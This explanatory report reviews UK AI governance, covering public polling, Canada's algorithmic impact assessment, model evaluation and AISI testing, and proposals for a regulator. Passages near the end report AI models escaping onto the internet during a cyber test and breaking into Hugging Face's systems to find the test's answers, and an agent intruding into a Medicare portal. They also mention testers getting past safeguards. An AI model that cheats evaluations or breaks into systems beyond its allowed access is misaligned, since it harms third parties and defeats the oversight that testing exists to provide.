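The institute's 2025 poll is better than most in one respect, because some of its questions mentioned a drawback. In one, 89% agreed that AI products should not go on sale until "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". In another, only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. The drawback in the first question is vague, though. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, and fewer might have agreed with this one if it had mentioned delaying a cancer test.

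The most serious difficulty is that public demand for regulation does not show which rules would work. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, polled 3,727 adults with Ipsos in 2025 and also found a lack of trust. It concluded that the Government should strengthen the existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing AI bill, according to Hersey's *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (2025). Helen Margetts, a panellist at the 2023 event, co-wrote the think tank's paper, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*. The paper used similar public attitudes to argue for a different policy. AWO's legal analysis traced what would happen to a worker or a mortgage applicant with a complaint, which makes it much better evidence of which rules are missing than an opinion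 poll.

The prediction about trust and adoption is also open to doubt. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* (October 2026) reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust, so distrust has evidently not kept people away from chatbots. The institute's argument is stronger for public services. People can choose whether to use a chatbot, but not how the state assesses their benefits, and those who distrust the system can only complain or campaign against it.

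### Public deliberation

The institute accepts part of this criticism. The researchers on the first survey said more deliberative research was needed to find out how people trade off specific benefits against specific concerns. In public deliberation, a smaller group spends hours or days hearing from experts and arguing about an issue, then makes recommendations. Participants have time to learn about the subject, and the result depends less on the wording of one question.

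The institute also argues that the public should have a say even where experts know more. According to its *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), policymakers and companies are already trading benefits against harms, and those decisions are legitimate only if people's views are part of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that the public knows too little. An engineer can estimate how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, but engineering expertise does not settle how many wrong rejections are acceptable for the sake of speed.

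The institute's longer work with the public includes *Making good*, a 2025 project in which it asked communities across the UK what AI for the "public good" would mean. According to its summary, people had diverse ideas of what was good, thought it included joy and was not just about technology, and wanted a society that supports everyone. These findings are some guide to what people value, but they are too general to help anyone draft a law.

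The Health Foundation, one of the institute's funders, came closer to the practical questions in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), which combined a national poll with a deliberative exercise across the UK. Ipsos, which did the research, reports in *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* that people saw large potential benefits from AI in health but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. This finding fits the institute's polling, and it comes from a field where people are unusually keen on AI.

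## Accountability, foundation models and AI assistants

Many respondents to the 2022 survey worried about who would be responsible if AI misread a cancer scan. The Ada Lovelace Institute had held an event on this kind of problem in 2020, when the discussion was mostly about software that governments used for one job. The Institute later had to deal with models that can do many different jobs, and with assistants built on them.

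### The algorithm accountability event, 2020

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, held *Regulating for algorithm accountability* online on 3 December 2020. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Regulating for algorithm accountability* (2020), the speakers included two officials, Benoit Deshaies of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets rules for federal departments, and Craig Jones, who led work on government data in New Zealand. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a New York campaign group on surveillance and had sat on the city's task force on automated decisions, also spoke. So did Helen Mountfield, the head of an Oxford college and chair of an Equality Task Force that had just proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act for the UK. Carly Kind and Anna Thomas, the directors of the two institutes, chaired the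 event.

Whittaker's *Global perspectives on regulating for algorithm accountability*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the panel's discussion of Canada and New Zealand. It links to a recording but does not identify who made which point, and it leaves out New York.

New York City achieved the least. It launched its task force in 2018 to recommend how the city should manage automated decisions. Some members complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems it was using, and the task force's 2019 report made only general recommendations.

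In New Zealand, 26 ministries and agencies had signed an Algorithm Charter. Signatories assess how risky each algorithm is and concentrate on those with a high or critical risk of unintended harm. They also promise to consult the people affected and to explain their decisions, for example by describing the algorithm in plain English. The charter includes a warning that a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. But signing is voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking the promises.

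Canada went furthest, with a binding directive that covers most federal bodies when they use software to make or recommend an administrative decision about a member of the public. Before using the software, they must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score.

To score a system, the department first answers questions about the system, its data and the effects of its decisions, including how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. Riskier answers earn more points, and the tool converts the total to a percentage of the maximum. The department then answers questions about its safeguards, such as consultation and checks on the data. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. Finally, the tool assigns the system to one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

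Suppose a department wants software to decide benefit applications, and the software gets 55% of the risk points. That puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. Strong safeguards would lower the score to about 47%, which is level II, where the software can decide by itself. Both levels require a peer review. At the time of the event, a level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

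A few points can therefore determine whether a human reviews someone's case, and the department scores itself. This is a weakness, but only the Canadian system set fixed consequences for each level of risk before anyone used the software.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ethics and accountability in practice* uses "actor" for whoever has to explain their conduct. In Canada, the actor is clearly the department. The Canadian Government also keeps the right to examine and test the system, including a supplier's proprietary software, when an audit or investigation requires it. A government can insist on this right as a customer, but only over models it buys.

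### *Under the radar?* and model testing

Foundation models make it much harder to identify who is accountable, because several companies contribute to the finished product and those in the middle of the chain can change how the model behaves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) warns that "fine-tuning", or training a model further on specialised data, can have unpredictable effects and may override safety features. A developer could therefore test its model honestly and still not know how safe the eventual product is. A fault in the model itself may affect hundreds of products at once.

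Governments had begun to rely on testing, or "evaluation", to manage these risks, and the institute wanted to know whether the tests were good enough. Between January and April 2024 its researchers interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the published research.

They found problems with both main methods. In benchmarking, testers score a model on a standard set of questions. A developer may have trained the model on those questions, which the institute compared to seeing the exam paper in advance. Small changes in wording can also alter the results. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its flaws. This can reveal flaws that a fixed test would miss, but it is slow and expensive, and the results depend on who is in the team and are hard to compare between teams.

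The institute was equally worried about who controlled the tests. Developers could choose which ones to run, and outside testers without an existing relationship with a company had trouble getting access. Interviewees said that bad results did not always change a company's decision to release a model, though sixteen interviews can't show how often this happened.

The institute ranked three possible uses of evaluations from most to least workable at the time: exploratory research to help policymakers decide which risks to prioritise, investigations of a particular model or company, and compulsory testing before release. It still wanted regulators to be able to block models that appeared unsafe, and it wanted more money for the science of testing. It also suggested keeping some test questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

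The study describes the field at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Testing has since become much more substantial. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). AISI found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology. Its testers could still get past every model's safeguards, but it took them 40 times longer than before.

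Some of the old difficulties remain. In one set of tests, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that this limits how far the results apply to the products customers use.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped onto the internet during a cyber test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. In 2024 the institute had worried about developers cheating on tests, but in this case the models cheated. The harm also happened during testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

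### The December 2025 event on AI assistants

The institute published *The regulation of delegation* on 1 December 2025. The report is about what it calls Advanced AI Assistants, products that are built on foundation models, hold natural conversations, adapt to the user and take on a human-like role, such as therapist or personal assistant. The law firm AWO, which had analysed the 2023 white paper for the institute, did the legal work.

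An event was due to follow on 10 December. The only evidence for it is a copy of a post by AWO inviting people to join the conversation about reform. No title, speakers or recording were found, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's page for its project on assistants, *How can (A)I help?*, lists no event, so it is uncertain whether the event took place.

The report itself is much better documented. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) sets out the report's four scenarios. Smakman, a researcher at the institute, helped commission the legal analysis.

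- A mental wellbeing assistant seems sympathetic but misses the signs that a user is getting worse, and never directs them to professional help.
- A personal assistant manages someone's shopping and investments, and makes choices that are not in their financial interest.
- A legal advice assistant, linked to a legal centre, gives wrong advice to someone on legal aid who is drafting a response about housing or benefits.
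- An AI companion gradually reinforces one ideology in its conversations with a user, whose political views become less tolerant.

The first scenario shows how protection can fail at each stage. Suppose the user talks to the wellbeing app every night, withdraws from their friends and becomes seriously depressed. Medical device rules could have required the company to show that the app was safe before selling it, but these apply only to products intended for a medical purpose, and an app marketed as "emotional support" probably falls outside them. In 2022, the institute objected to a similar loophole in the draft EU AI Act.

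A user harmed by an assistant will struggle to show what went wrong without an explanation of what it did in their case. Data protection law doesn't entitle them to one, only to general information about how the company processes their data.

The user could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company fell below the required standard of care. Courts have a good idea of what to expect from a competent therapist, but the standard for a chatbot is unclear. The user would also have to show that the app caused the illness or made it worse. English courts generally award damages for a recognised psychiatric illness, but not for loneliness or distress alone. The company might also argue that the user should have stopped using the app or looked for help elsewhere, although the product was designed to win their trust. If the user had paid for the app, consumer law might entitle them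 to a partial refund, but this would do little to compensate for a breakdown.

The law covers parts of this case, and a court might decide a similar claim in the user's favour. The phrase "insufficient protection", which Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes from the report's conclusion, therefore better describes the scenario than "no meaningful protection", which MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes as the study's finding.

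The AI companion is a harder case because the user may not feel harmed. People with intolerant views usually think they are right, and are unlikely to complain about how they acquired those views. Individual claims are therefore a poor way to deal with the problem, however easy the law makes them. Smakman accepts that there are "no easy fixes", and the institute left its recommendations for later.

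### The call for a regulator, July 2026

The institute had already proposed five tests for an AI bill in August 2025, including who decides what "safe AI" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

In a report published on 13 July 2026, the institute called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel developers to provide their models for testing, set conditions for public release, and step in when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute praised AISI's technical ability but said that AISI depended on companies' co-operation and had no connection to regulatory action. AISI might therefore discover a serious risk that no one is required to address.

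This went further than the institute's advice to the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, when it suggested starting with voluntary agreements. It is also hard to reconcile with *Under the radar?*, which ranked compulsory testing before release as the least workable use of evaluations. A regulator that delays a model's release must be able to defend its tests, probably in court and against a company that knows the model far better. AISI's progress makes this more realistic than it was in 2024, but a gap remains between laboratory results and real use.

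The proposal would also do little by itself for the user of the wellbeing app. Release conditions might make the underlying model better at recognising a crisis, but the user would still need evidence and a workable claim against somebody, so liability for harm needs separate reform.

### The case against new powers

The Government's position has been that existing law already covers AI, which is one argument against a new regulator. Among existing regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Ashurst expects to raise the standard organisations must meet. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme for firms to test AI under live conditions.

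AWO's scenarios are the best reply. In the one about the wellbeing app, several laws apply, yet the user may still get nothing from them. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the data, finance and communications regulators have published guidance on AI but avoided enforcing the law, and other regulators lack the money or expertise to do much.

The other argument is that voluntary testing works, and a good deal of evidence supports it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting excellent technical staff on lower pay than the private sector offers. Several other countries' safety institutes use its testing software, Inspect. AISI did all this without legal powers, and companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could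 block their product.

But AISI could not count on this access. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI then resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

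The episode supports the institute's warning about voluntary co-operation but shows the limits of the remedy it proposes. A British law on access would have given the companies contradictory instructions from two governments, and they might have delayed their British releases rather than defy Washington. The law could at least have kept an untested model off the British market, but it could not have guaranteed AISI early access.

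Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow and that it do more research on verification, or ways to check that AI systems follow agreed rules. These ideas are sensible but do not settle who could stop a dangerous release. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but has no power to respond if the developer refuses.

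Two parliamentary committees have since taken a similar view to the institute's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body for the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). This would help stop companies passing responsibility along the chain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment, and weak controls on what companies do with models before release. The July test escape illustrates why the last of these matters. The committee also notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and wants an international convention as well as domestic law.

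The Government took a small step in October, when it said it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. This resembles the incident record the institute proposed in 2023. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive. She also said that reporting would achieve little unless organisations monitored what their AI agents were doing. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose.

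### *Measuring Up* and evidence that governance works

Whichever powers Britain adopts, it will need a way to tell whether they work. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, describes the institute's May 2026 report on this, *Measuring Up*. In Horton's account, the institute complains that governments check whether organisations have published principles or completed risk assessments, but rarely whether these steps reduce harm. It recommends shared measures of success, independent audits and continuous monitoring.

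*Measuring Up* may not have been about this. In the same week, one of the institute's associate directors published an article called *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) about whether AI makes the public sector more productive. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* also describes an institute briefing on productivity. Horton may have been writing about a separate report with a similar name, or may have misdescribed this one.

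The distinction between activity and results is useful either way. AISI has tested more than 30 models, which is a measure of activity. The number of vulnerabilities that developers fixed because of its tests would be a better measure of whether it has made anyone safer, though it would leave out the flaws AISI missed.

An auditor could check the Canadian assessment more directly by taking a sample of refused benefit claims at levels II and III, working out how many were wrong, and seeing whether the human decision-makers at level III had caught mistakes the software made. If they had not, the difference between 47% and 55% would matter much less than the directive implies. Counting completed questionnaires would show only that departments had filled in the form.
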